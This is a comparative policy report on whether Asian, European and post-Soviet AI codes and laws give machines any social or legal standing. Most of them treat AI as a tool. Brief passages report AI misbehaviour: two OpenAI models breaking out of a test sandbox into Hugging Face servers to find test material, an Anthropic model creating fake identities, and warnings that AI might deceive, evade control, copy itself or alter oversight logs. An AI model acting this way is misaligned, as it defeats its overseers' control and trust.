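### Does Confucian harmony soften the line?

*Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), an early survey of the Chinese AI industry, makes the simplest version of the Confucian claim. It argues that human and artificial intelligence could coexist in China without either replacing the other, because of thousands of years of Confucian thought about moderation and harmony. But this is a claim about Chinese culture, and it predates all four documents.

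*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the 2019 Principles with those of an EU expert group and traces the Chinese emphasis on harmony to a Confucian ideal of balance, which people reach by controlling extreme passions. The paper argues that this explains why the Chinese text describes goals for society while the European one sets limits to protect individuals. It adds that robots are assistants and companions in the Chinese vision of the future, whereas Western films tend to show them in revolt.

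The philosopher David Gunkel holds a relational view, on which a machine's moral standing depends more on how people relate to it than on what goes on inside it. Confucian ethics also starts from relationships, such as those between parent and child or ruler and subject. If a robot came to fill such a role, a Confucian might conclude that people owed it something. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) reports that Gunkel explored this overlap in 2020, but that his 2012 book on the moral standing of machines did not mention Asian philosophy, so he had reached his view without drawing on Confucian ethics.

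Others draw the opposite conclusion from Confucian premises. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that AI lacks genuine feeling and authentic human connection, both of which the Confucian tradition considers essential. Simulated companions could therefore disrupt family and social ties and, with them, harmony. A Confucian who accepts this would want a firmer line between people and machines.

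*Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World* (Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, 2025), published in the philosophy journal of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, compares China and Russia. It argues that Western ideas of responsible innovation assume open public debate, which neither country relies on. In China, according to the paper, officials and experts act as moral mediators between state and society, much as scholar-officials did under the emperors. Responsibility there means virtue and harmony, while in Russia it means serving the common good and technological sovereignty.

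Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, though, treat harmony as order among people. They describe trustworthy AI in China as primarily "an instrument of social coherence and stability", which makes it a tool. They cite a collection of Chinese values for training language models that defines harmony as social stability, harmony between classes and the harmonious development of humans and nature, with no mention of machines. They also cite a comparison in which the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen avoided confrontation and disagreed more politely than Western ones. That may show that Chinese culture shapes how a model talks, but politeness does not give a model higher standing.

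Their use of the official texts is less reliable. They present harmony and friendliness as one of the main imperatives of the 2021 Norms, but it was a heading only in 2019 and is a phrase within one of the six requirements in 2021. They also write that provisions of the Norms had passed into China's data security and personal information laws by 2021. The legislature adopted both laws before the committee published the Norms, so any borrowing was probably from the laws into the Norms.

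Fung and Etienne have a similar problem. As evidence that Chinese principles impose softer constraints, they cite the statement that AI should eliminate discrimination "as much as possible". Those words come from China Daily's English version. The Chinese original calls for eliminating bias and discrimination without that qualification, as does New America's translation. Fung and Etienne's other example, that developers should "continuously improve" transparency, is in the original.

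They also offer a good counterexample to the cultural explanation. Japan has a similar Buddhist and Confucian heritage and is a pioneer in robotics, yet they find a mood of doom there and note its cyberpunk films. They attribute China's more optimistic picture of robots partly to the country's isolation before the 1980s, when Western dystopian fiction hardly reached it, an explanation that doesn't depend on Confucianism.

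Mikhailovsky and Seredkina themselves mention Poonam Pandey's more general objection that writers on responsible innovation impose simplistic cultural frames on India. The same objection applies to reading an ancient philosophy of machines into a few words of a Chinese ministry document.

The documents support the part of the Confucian reading that concerns relations among people. They put the public interest first and rely heavily on self-discipline. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) quotes similar priorities from a national engineering ethics textbook, in which "obligation precedes rights" and "harmony precedes conflict".

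China's codes give almost no support to the stronger claim about machines. That report finds a "strong interest" in partner-like robots, but among academics and in local practice and popular culture. Even Chinese experts are divided. *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021), a paper in a Chinese engineering journal, lists the allocation of rights between machines and humans among the ethical risks that have already emerged. Russia's code gives the machine the same status as China's codes do, although Russia has no Confucian tradition to draw on.

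### How officials and the Party describe AI now

The official vocabulary has changed little. In November 2025, China (2025) resubmitted its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative to a UN commission, and the Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, again starts from *yi ren wei ben* ("people-centred"). Officials have, however, changed their view of how capable the machines are.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping asked how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think. The verb he used, *xiangchu*, normally describes people who live or work together. His proposals covered open cooperation, safety and control, exchange between civilisations and global governance. None of them gave the machine any standing, although the speech would have been a natural place to signal a softer line if Chinese leaders were moving towards one.

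A week later, Zhong Yan (2026) quoted Xi's question in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong was writing about a security test in which two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of their isolated environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

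Zhong first jokes in the article that the real culprit was not a person, then explains that AI has no malice and was only completing its task. Zhong criticises American policy for paying too little attention to safety and calls on leading companies to fit their models with guardrails. Zhong also thinks AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide and records that let people trace what they did. Although the article jokingly casts AI as the culprit, all its remedies are for people to carry out.

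Other official statements are plainer. In the summer of 2026, 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported that Jiang Yi, a spokesman for China's planning agency, wants AI development to be led by people, used by people and kind to people. The last phrase goes back to Mencius, the most famous Confucian after Confucius, who used it to describe a virtuous person. Official AI policy does, then, contain a Confucian phrase, and in it the machine is kind to people. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), an essay from a Chinese reading society, calls AI first of all an advanced technical tool that humans created.

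In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in Qiushi in November 2026, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution and that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that such systems might develop goals that humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival. These systems are certainly agents by the engineers' standard, but Qing Yuan treats them as objects of governance and does not suggest that their independence gives them rights or makes them answerable.

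The essay also bears on the Confucian question, because it discusses how cultures differ as relations between humans and machines change. According to Qing Yuan, Western countries start from the rights of the individual, while developing countries balance individual and public interests and care more about a fair chance to develop. He mentions no difference over the standing of machines, though a Party writer who believed that China was gentler towards them would have had good reason to include it.

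*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on the journal's website, urges countries to abandon the "tool-isation" (*gongjuhua*) of AI. The term refers to governments using AI as an instrument of rivalry, though it could be misread as a claim about what AI is. The article also calls for humanity's common values to shape the values of AI, an idea close to the one behind Russia's values check. It insists that AI always remain under human control and ends by comparing AI to a "thousand-li horse", a legendary steed that people must learn to ride. A horse has a will of its own, but it has an owner, and its rider is expected to control it.

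### The AI law still to come

China has no comprehensive national law on AI, as Qin Jianhang reported for the business magazine Caixin in November (*中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). The government has instead regulated particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. In April 2026 it added trial measures on ethics review. CSET translated an earlier draft of these as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

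China is preparing a general AI law, but it may not come soon. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, planned to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The national legislature's plan for the year is more cautious. It calls for research and drafting, with deliberation only if circumstances allow, according to *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (Chen Lei, 2026), an article in the newspaper Legal Daily. The planning agency promised in November to move faster and to set safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

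None of these announcements mentions the legal status of AI. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that his priorities for the next three to five years are clearer rules on training data, stronger legal backing for the registration and safety assessment of algorithms, and a clear division of liability among developers, providers and users. He did not include AI itself among the parties that might be liable.

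Scholars have also written model laws, including the text in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) and a proposal from Zhejiang University in October 2026. Neither is a government draft. The legislature could still define the status of AI, but it may see little need to, since a Hangzhou court has already held under existing law that an AI system is not a civil subject.

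## Which documents came closest to treating the machine as a member of society?

A single sentence in the ethical guidelines of Japan's AI researchers comes closest to treating machines as members of society. Proposals by lawyers and legislators in Russia, the European Union and South Korea went further and would have let robots own property or pay for damage, but none became law. Most of these ideas date from December 2016 to October 2017, and some of the drafters knew of the others' work.

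### A condition for joining society

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's leading professional association for AI researchers, published its guidelines in February 2017. The first eight articles are about the conduct of the members themselves, who should respect privacy, keep AI under control, make no false claims about their work and warn the public of dangers.

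Under Article 9 of the English edition of JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, AI must abide by the same policies as JSAI's members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". Here "society" means society at large (*shakai* in the Japanese text), although an English reader could take it to mean JSAI itself, which is a *gakkai*, or association.

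The Japanese original also sets a slightly different test, requiring that AI *be able* to follow the guidelines as well as a JSAI member does. This makes Article 9 an entry requirement for future machines rather than a current duty for existing ones.

The original sets a stricter standard for machines than for people. It requires members only to "endeavour" to act by the guidelines, although the English edition says "comply". A researcher who fails to do so remains a member of society, as does a baby who couldn't follow any of the articles, but an AI system that can't follow them is not admitted.

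It is hard to picture a machine meeting this requirement, because the committee wrote the other articles for researchers. Article 6 transfers easily. It rules out false or unclear claims, so the Anthropic model that created fake identities during a security test would have broken it. Article 5 is stranger when applied to a machine. It makes members responsible for keeping AI under control, so an AI system that joined society would have to help control AI, including itself. Under Article 8, members should always strive for self-improvement, a modest expectation of researchers that would be alarming if applied to a machine that can rewrite its own code. The guidelines contain no test for whether a system qualifies, and they appoint nobody to decide.

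### What the ethics committee wanted

Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, who chaired the ethics committee, explained the article in a statement on 28 February 2017. He described the guidelines as reflexive, meaning that they also apply to what researchers make by following them (Matsuo 2017). He compared this to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect its own existence, in that order of priority.

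The comparison with Asimov's laws is a little surprising, because in slides from June 2016 the committee had worried that people outside the field were about to issue something like "three laws of AI" without enough thought, and that such rules would become a political or marketing tool. The comparison is also inexact. Asimov's robots have their own special laws, whereas Article 9 holds AI to the rules that human researchers follow. Article 9 also lacks the robots' general duty to obey people and their duty to protect themselves.

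Another of Matsuo's reasons was that he thought many Japanese readers could easily imagine AI as a member of society, because they grew up with Astro Boy, a heroic robot child, and Doraemon, a robot cat who lives with a family. He also mentioned the debate in the EU about giving robots legal personhood. He expected Article 9 to make people ask what being a member of society means and what it would mean for AI to comply with ethical guidelines. He wrote that the committee intended the article to start that discussion.

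He also acknowledged that the guidelines would change little in the short term. JSAI had no immediate plans to check research or submitted papers against them. Treating Article 9 as the settled view of Japanese researchers therefore gives it more weight than its drafters did.

The discussion took place at an open meeting in Nagoya that May. According to JSAI's detailed report, Matsuo told the audience that the technology did not exist yet and that the article was for the "high-level AI" of the future. Arisa Ema, a committee member who studies science and society, sorted the ethics documents of the time into research ethics, AI ethics and "ethical AI", meaning AI that itself behaves morally. She placed most of JSAI's guidelines under research ethics but Article 9 under ethical AI.

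Danit Gal, who represented an ethics initiative of the engineering association IEEE, asked the sharpest questions. According to JSAI's summary of the exchange, she pointed out that people do not fully understand human intelligence, yet build AI in their own image and then expect it to be as accountable as they are. She asked whether the drafters should also consider giving AI rights and obligations if the guidelines recognised it as a possible member of society, and said they did not seem to have discussed this.

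Matsuo replied by again citing Astro Boy, along with *yaoyorozu no kami*, the countless gods of Japanese tradition. Another panellist thought the law would need to recognise AI as a person. Gal asked whether an AI partner would get basic rights such as freedom of expression. Panellists answered that it would deserve that freedom, and that an AI system would have to communicate with people to fulfil its responsibilities as a member of society. The second part of this answer bases free speech on the machine's duties, and does not depend on whether the machine has interests of its own.

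Article 9 would make a qualifying machine a quasi-subject by giving it duties, but it would not protect any of the machine's own interests. JSAI's members could delete a fully compliant system without breaking any article. Admitting a machine to society would not relieve its developers of their duties either, since Article 7 still requires members to verify the effects of the AI they have developed and to try to prevent misuse.

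### The government's version

In October 2016 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications convened an expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, which drew on JSAI's ethics committee to set its agenda and shared several members with it. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a critical history based on official documents and interviews with three of the experts involved, compares the resulting texts. The group kept principles such as privacy, fairness and accountability but, despite its ties to JSAI, dropped the idea that AI itself should follow them.

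The Conference toward AI Network Society's *AI Utilization Guidelines* (2019) list the parties involved in using AI as developers, service providers, business users, consumers, data providers and third parties whose interests the technology affects. AI systems are not on the list, even though a footnote extends the definition of AI to future systems, possibly including artificial general intelligence. The guidelines also aim for people to enjoy the benefits of AI "in harmony with AI networks", but, like China's norms, they refer to harmony without giving the machine any standing.

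The main national text, the Japanese government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (March 2019), is even plainer in treating AI as a tool rather than a member of society. It describes a society in which people use AI "as a tool" to show more of their abilities and creativity. They must decide for themselves how to use it and should not become too dependent on it. Responsibility for the consequences lies with those who develop, deliver and use AI, depending on the nature of the problem. The document avoids a strict definition of AI and treats it as "highly complex information systems in general".

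The more cautious wording may reflect a dispute over human control, which one person who helped draft the earlier principles recalled in an interview. The computer scientists in the group expected people to lose control of AI eventually, while the legal scholars insisted that people had to keep it. The group settled on abstract, non-binding language that both sides could accept. A sentence about machines joining society would have reopened the dispute.

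The other reason was diplomacy. The government wanted principles that both the United States and China would accept, and the council that wrote the *Social Principles* compared its wording closely with European and other texts. It even dropped a proposed ban on military AI, although the idea came from the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war. If the council thought pacifism would be too contentious abroad, it probably saw little diplomatic value in treating robots as citizens.

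JSAI's Article 9 still seems to be in force. The association's board would have to approve any revision, and its ethics committee's list of announcements from August 2021 to June 2026 includes none. The committee has since issued a message on large generative models and proposals for the association's fortieth anniversary. Japan therefore has a professional code that leaves open the possibility that machines could become members of society, and a government policy that treats them as tools. Neither JSAI nor the government seems to have felt any need to reconcile the two.

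### Does Japanese culture explain Article 9?

Matsuo's explanation was cultural, and many AI researchers in Japan share it. On this view, sometimes called techno-animism, a tradition that finds spirits in natural objects separates people from things less firmly than Western thought does, so a robot companion seems less threatening. Ichikawa (2022) makes a related argument in *Ethical Risks of Intelligent Dialogue Systems*, published in JSAI's journal, that Europe's AI principles may reflect a European view of how humans relate to machines. Developers of conversational systems therefore face ethical risks from cultural differences about that relationship, as well as the familiar ones about privacy and discrimination.

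The guidelines grew out of a dispute over a journal cover. As *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* recounts, JSAI's journal held a competition for its cover, and the winning picture showed a humanoid maid as a young woman with a broom in one hand and a book in the other. Critics called it blatantly sexist. Ema then persuaded the association to set up an ethics committee. In the guidelines it eventually produced, the committee asks members to be fair and to avoid discrimination in general, but does not mention sexism.

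According to the same history, science fiction served a purpose here. Friendly robots draw attention to a bright future, and rules for machines that don't exist yet require nothing of anyone today. Meanwhile, the male-dominated profession that chose the cover could carry on as before. Matsuo's statement gives this reading some support, since he approvingly quoted a panellist who said that the public should first learn that AI researchers "are not mad scientists".

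This explains why JSAI wanted guidelines, but not why it wanted this article. A promise to keep AI a tool for ever would surely have reassured the public at least as well. The cartoons do help explain why the committee thought its readers would welcome the idea of machines as members of society, or at least not find it ridiculous.

They don't explain much more than that. The experts who drafted the government's texts came from the same culture, and some were the same people, yet within two years they had called AI a tool. The three interviewees could not even agree on whether those texts were Japanese in any meaningful sense:

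- One, who sat on the council behind the *Social Principles*, concluded that they reflected no specifically Japanese values.
- Another thought the phrase "AI network society" expressed a Japanese way of thinking, in which subject and object are not separate and humans and AI depend on each other.
- The last traced that phrase to a struggle between three ministries. The communications ministry could claim AI for itself by stressing networks, whereas calling AI an industry or a technology would have handed it to a rival.

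Three people are a small sample, but the last explanation is a reason to be careful about reading a worldview into a policy term. The kind of body that wrote Article 9 explains it better. A learned society that wanted to provoke debate could include a speculative sentence that a government would have to leave out if it wanted other states to adopt its principles. The proposals from Europe and Russia support this explanation, since nobody there appealed to Shinto gods.

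### South Korea's robot friends

A decade earlier, in 2007, South Korea's commerce and industry ministry had experts draft a bolder document, the Robot Ethics Charter, when it hoped to see service robots in ordinary homes. The draft's stated goal was a human-centred ethics that would let people and robots prosper together.

The charter placed obligations on both people and robots, who were to respect the dignity of life together. A robot was to be a friend, helper and companion that obeyed human commands and did not hurt people. Manufacturers had to build robots that respected human dignity, and users had to respect robots as friends and not abuse or illegally modify them.

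The robot thus had duties of its own, which Article 9 does not give any existing machine. The ban on users abusing robots is harder to interpret. It may protect the robot as a moral patient, but it may also protect children who would learn cruelty from watching, or bystanders whom a tampered machine could injure. Since the draft combined abuse with illegal modification in one clause, it is at least as plausible that the ban was meant for safety. The draft also required the robot to obey every order, which gives it a rather low position in society even if it is called a friend.

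The government never adopted the draft. A 2008 law on promoting intelligent robots provided for an ethics charter, but defined it as a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use them. This definition left out the draft's references to robots' duties and friendships.

South Korea's current position is conventional. The journalist 안 (2026) notes in *AI 만든 이들의 '위험 경고'…한국형 행동강령 논의할 때* that the ethics principles ministries issued on 21 August 2026 are a voluntary guide built around human-centredness, privacy, fairness, responsibility and safety. In the preamble, the government calls on every *juche* connected with AI to help solve the problems it brings. *Juche* is the Korean form of the Chinese *zhuti*, and as in China's norms, it means a participant rather than a philosophical subject.

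안 thinks the principles are too general and wants a Korean code that specifies what AI should and should not do. Like the 2007 charter, such a code would be worded as rules for the machine, but it would be meant to give companies a shared standard for building their systems. Nobody in this debate has proposed reviving the charter's idea of friendship between humans and robots.

### Robots with money of their own

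Three other proposals dealt with commerce and damage rather than friendship. They addressed who would be bound by a robot's contracts, or who would pay when a robot that had learned from experience did something its maker could not have predicted.

The Russian one came from the private sector. Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder of the internet company Mail.Ru Group and an investor in robotics, commissioned the law firm Dentons to draft amendments to the Civil Code, which they published in December 2016. The draft introduced the "robot-agent", a robot that its owner had chosen to let take part in commerce and whose design suited it for that. It would have worked roughly like this:

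1. The owner enters the robot in a public register.
2. The robot receives property that is separate from the owner's other assets.
3. It can acquire rights and obligations in its own name, for instance by making a contract.
4. If it fails to meet an obligation, it answers for this with its separate property.

If a shop let a robot-agent order its stock and the robot ordered a hundred times too much milk, the supplier would have a claim against the robot's funds. The arrangement would work much as a small company does, and the draft borrowed openly from company law. In Kurki's terms, the robot would have several parts of the bundle of legal personality, including property and contracts, but it could still be owned.

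The resemblance to a company is also the draft's main weakness, because the shop could already set up a subsidiary, give it some money and let it use the robot, without a new kind of legal person. Russian legal scholars also criticised the idea as premature. Nobody brought the draft before the State Duma, and clause 3.2 of Russia's ethics code took the opposite approach five years later. The robot-agent was never Russian policy, although foreign writers sometimes cite it as if it had been.

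The European Parliament's proposal had more authority. On 16 February 2017, twelve days before Matsuo's statement, the Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had led the work on it. The Parliament asked the European Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation, to consider several ways of handling damage caused by robots. Most were ordinary, such as compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. The last was to create, "in the long run", a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

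The Parliament never worked out where such a robot would get its money. Presumably its makers, owners or users would have had to pay into a fund, and the electronic person would have been just a name for that fund. The resolution also gave the robot no interests, and it stated that, for the time being, a human and not a robot had to be responsible.

The resolution discussed Asimov's laws and regarded them as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots, because nobody could convert the laws into machine code. The Parliament therefore left ethical duties with people, although it also proposed electronic persons. The Japanese researchers at JSAI took the opposite view and wanted machines to follow ethical rules, but they did not address liability.

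The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, rejected legal personality for robots in May 2017, partly because manufacturers might take less care if their machines bore the liability. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the Commission, arguing that the proposal was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and on ideas from science fiction. The Commission did not take up the proposal.

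The Parliament then changed its mind. In an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, it wrote that AI systems "have neither legal personality nor human conscience" and that their sole task was to serve humanity. It proposed making their operators liable instead. The Parliament had no legal status to revoke, because its earlier resolution had only asked for the option to be studied.

By then the phrase had spread to South Korea. In July 2017 Park Young-sun, a member of the National Assembly, introduced a bill for a basic law on robots. It would have required the state to prepare policies to give robots the status of electronic persons with specific rights and duties, and to settle who would be responsible for damage and how victims would be compensated. The bill left nearly all the details to those policies. The Assembly never voted on it, and it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended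 in May 2020.

Park's bill went further than the European resolution because it would have required the government to act, while the resolution only called for the idea to be considered. But an individual legislator proposed the bill, so it is weak evidence that South Korea as a state ever regarded robots as persons.

### A citizen with no statute

The best-known case has the least supporting text. In October 2017, the organisers of an investment conference in Riyadh announced that Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. On its face, this went further than any of the drafts, since citizenship normally brings a passport, state protection and the right to live in the country.

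The Saudi government published no law or decree explaining what a robot citizen could do, and Hanson Robotics continued to exhibit Sophia as its product. If Sophia had really been a citizen, the company could hardly have owned it, and switching it off might have prompted a police investigation.

Critics mostly objected that Sophia was treated better than people in Saudi Arabia. Sophia appeared on stage without a headscarf or a male guardian, at a time when Saudi women needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad. Many migrant workers had lived in the country for decades with no prospect of citizenship. Kurki seems right to call the episode a marketing stunt. It deserves less attention than the Korean bill, which would have required the government to act.

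### Yi Zeng and the machine's own interests

All these proposals gave the machine duties, money or a title. The Korean charter may have come close to protecting it, but none of them clearly addressed what people might owe a machine for its own sake. Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, addressed that question in his own *Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles* of 2018.

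Zeng's principles set obligations for both AI and people. AI should benefit people and keep them safe, while people should show empathy towards AI and not be prejudiced against it. They should also respect its privacy, as long as it reveals what they need to know for their own security. This answers the last of the four questions from the start of this report differently from Japan's Article 9. A privacy rule could serve a human purpose, such as protecting a company's trade secrets, but empathy makes little sense towards something that can't have anything at stake.

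The principles therefore make sense as provisions for a later kind of AI that might have experiences. They are harder to apply to a present-day chatbot, because safety researchers try to read a model's internal workings to catch deception, and a strong right to privacy would obstruct them. Zeng's exception for human security probably allows such research, but it then allows so much inspection that little privacy remains. The principles do not establish who would decide how much people need to know.

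Zeng's other work suggests that this is not a signal from the Chinese government, even though he is an influential scholar with official roles. Neither the Beijing principles nor the 2019 governance principles of the government committee on which he sat include empathy for AI or respect for its privacy.

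## Do other states and company charters take a different line?

Most other governments have reached the same conclusion as Russia and China, though in different ways. South Korea wrote an explicit clause on the status of AI and later dropped it. Under Vietnam's law, AI may not take over human responsibility, while Kazakhstan's law treats AI only as something with an owner. Company charters refer more often to partnership with machines, but they too keep responsibility with people.

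### South Korea's status clause

In December 2020 South Korea's government published voluntary ethics standards with a short appendix on the status of AI. Few national codes address the question so directly. The standards describe AI as a means for human beings, but add that they do not advocate "human species-centrism" or human selfishness. They do not presuppose "strong AI", meaning a machine that could feel, be aware of itself and really think, and they do not treat AI as an independent person.

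The standards were written for machines that are not sentient, so they would not cover a sentient machine if a company built one. This limits their scope but does not deny such a machine standing. Clause 3.2 of Russia's code goes further, because it keeps responsibility with people however capable the machine becomes.

The disclaimer about species is harder to explain, because the same standards plainly rank people above machines. They describe a human being as a living creature with a body and reason, whose value is not interchangeable with a machine's, and AI as a tool that human life needs. The disclaimer may have been a concession to animals, to some future AI, or to philosophers who deny that membership of a species gives anyone special worth.

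Fourteen months earlier, President Moon Jae-in had used warmer language in the South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), telling developers and entrepreneurs that AI was "the companion of humanity". He was launching an industrial policy, and the standards did not repeat the phrase.

South Korea's binding law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The act's purpose, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), is to protect human rights and dignity while strengthening the country's competitiveness. The act defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. The list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) includes duties for businesses that use "high-impact" AI,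 such as systems that assess loans or control medical devices, and fines for violations. No article heading concerns the status of the machine. Under an official guideline on operators' duties, businesses must arrange human management and supervision, among other things.

Article 27 of the Act provides for national ethics principles, which the government issued in August 2026. They update the 2020 standards (Money Today, 2026) and drop the status clause. The 2026 principles define "AI actors" as individuals and organisations, much as Russia's code does. According to the explanatory notes, users should recognise their own role and responsibility and not shift them onto AI.

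Those notes also concede that people now use AI as more than a tool that follows instructions, since it takes on complex judgments and tasks. But the person remains the *juche* of judgment and choice, and here, unlike in the preamble, the word means a philosophical subject. AI is still a tool, because responsibility never passes to it.

The notes even treat the machine's independence as a reason to be stricter with people. They explain that an ordinary tool works only when somebody directs it, whereas a system that judges for itself makes it harder to find out who was responsible. Everyone involved should therefore know their role in advance. The notes also warn that more autonomous AI might deceive people, evade their control or copy itself.

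So in 2026 the government expected far more capable machines than it had in 2020, yet it removed the only passage that discussed what such machines would be. It may have wanted to keep a philosophical argument out of a guide for businesses. The government has promised case-based guidance and checklists to help people apply the principles, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026).

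### A thing with an owner in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law on 17 November 2025. The law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), defines an AI system as "an object of information technology" that runs on one or more models. *Kazakhstan establishes national platform under new AI legislation* (Usmanova, 2025) reports that the presidential office described the law as formally recognising AI systems as tools. The law's unofficial English translation does not use the word "tool" in its definitions or its rules on responsibility, but the law still treats AI systems as tools because it gives every system an owner, possessor or user and assigns no duties to the system itself.

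Article 8 makes everyone involved in creating and operating AI systems responsible "for the activities of artificial intelligence systems", according to their role. Article 24 leaves compensation for harm to the Civil Code. Article 23 protects a work made with AI only if a human contributed creatively to it, so the machine cannot be an author. A prompt can have its own copyright if a person wrote it creatively.

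A machine could be owned and still have some standing. The robot-agent in the 2016 Russian draft would have had both an owner and property of its own. Kazakhstan's law, by contrast, provides no register, fund or contract through which a system could acquire anything.

Its treatment of autonomy is more unusual. Article 17 sorts systems into three groups:

- **Low autonomy:** the system offers recommendations or options, and a person always makes the final choice.
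- **Medium autonomy:** the system decides, but a person can correct or cancel the decision.
- **High autonomy:** the system decides, and correction by a person is "completely excluded or technically impossible".

An earlier draft would have banned the creation and release of fully autonomous systems, but the final law leaves highly autonomous ones to other legislation. Parliament therefore allowed for systems whose decisions nobody can reverse, while Article 8 still requires owners and users to keep every system under continuous control. The two provisions are consistent only if control can mean less than correcting a decision, such as switching the system off before it makes another.

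The lawyer Yekaterina Khamidullina has a more practical complaint, that the law does not clearly distinguish between foreign suppliers such as OpenAI, the local firms that build their models into products, and the Kazakh owners of those products. Suppose a bank in Almaty buys a loan-screening system that a local firm has built on an American model, and the system turns down good applicants. Although none of the three companies could blame the system itself, each could still blame the other two.

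### Vietnam's ban on replacing people

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. Under Article 4, AI "shall not replace human authority and responsibility", and people must be able to oversee and intervene in all its decisions and actions (translation by the government news service, VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

AI is the grammatical subject of that sentence, but a machine could hardly break the rule, whereas an official could by signing whatever a system proposed. Article 27 addresses this case by barring AI systems in public administration from replacing the decision-maker's authority or responsibility, and by making the decision-maker answerable for reviewing and using their results. A tax inspector who relies on a wrong assessment cannot excuse the error by blaming the software.

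Article 29 goes further than most laws on compensation. If a hospital runs a high-risk diagnostic system exactly as the rules require and the system still misses a tumour, the hospital must compensate the patient. It may then ask the provider or developer to reimburse it, subject to any agreement between them. The hospital does not have to pay only in a few cases, such as an event beyond anyone's control or harm that the patient deliberately caused.

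Vietnam's law also prohibits disabling or falsifying the mechanisms for human oversight. Some AI agents might do this themselves, for instance by altering a log that records their mistakes. But under Article 2 the law applies only to organisations and individuals, so the agent itself could not be in breach, and an inspector would have to look for a person or company whose act or neglect allowed it.

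### Brazil and the post-Soviet model law

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, but the lower house also has to approve it. A 2026 survey by the Ukrainian parliament's research service still listed Brazil among the countries working on bills. The bill uses the term "agents of artificial intelligence" for the developers, distributors and organisations that use AI. The term would therefore refer to the companies responsible for the software, although an engineer would take "AI agent" to mean the software itself.

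The original 2023 version of the bill required suppliers and operators to repair any damage in full, however autonomous the system was. The Senate's version instead leaves most cases to existing consumer and civil law, and makes a system's autonomy one factor in deciding which liability rule applies. Greater autonomy could therefore change what a victim has to prove, but it could not make the system itself liable.

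The post-Soviet draft model law on AI is the plainest about legal personality, at least as commentators read it. The parliaments of the Commonwealth of Independent States, which links most former Soviet republics, jointly prepare model laws that members may copy but need not. *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies* (Tereschenko and Tokolov, 2025) infers from the draft's title, which refers to technologies, that "no technology could be a person at law".

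A law's title is a poor argument about AI's legal status, because a parliament could call a robot a technology and still let it own property, just as it lets a company own property without calling it a human being. Tereschenko and Tokolov themselves describe AI's legal personality as one of the most controversial issues in many countries, and say that good regulation requires a theoretical solution. The model law's drafters appear to have chosen an answer without supplying that theory.

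The answer also does not settle who is liable. According to Tereschenko and Tokolov, the member states have yet to decide when the rights holder, the developer or the operator should be liable, and whether under civil, administrative, financial or criminal law. The states' existing definitions of AI give little help. Uzbekistan's 2024 strategy calls AI a set of technological solutions that imitate human knowledge and skills. A Kyrgyz law of 2022 lists AI as a sector of the economy, alongside programming and robotics, rather than as something that could be a person.

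### Peaceful coexistence in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates' 2024 AI charter uses friendlier language about machines. Its twelve principles include stronger human-machine ties and "peaceful coexistence with AI". Diplomats normally use "peaceful coexistence" for countries that might otherwise fight, so the phrase seems to treat AI as the other party in a relationship.

The charter's other principles make this reading hard to defend. They call for human oversight and accountability in the use of AI. Coexistence here means that the technology should improve people's lives without endangering their safety or rights, and the charter gives people no corresponding duty to the machine.

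In June 2025 the country's leaders went further and announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. This title implies a higher status than "quasi-member of society", the term used in the Japanese researchers' guidelines. But the system's job is to analyse decisions and give advice. Cabinets have long used statisticians and spreadsheets to help with such work, and the ministers still make the decisions.

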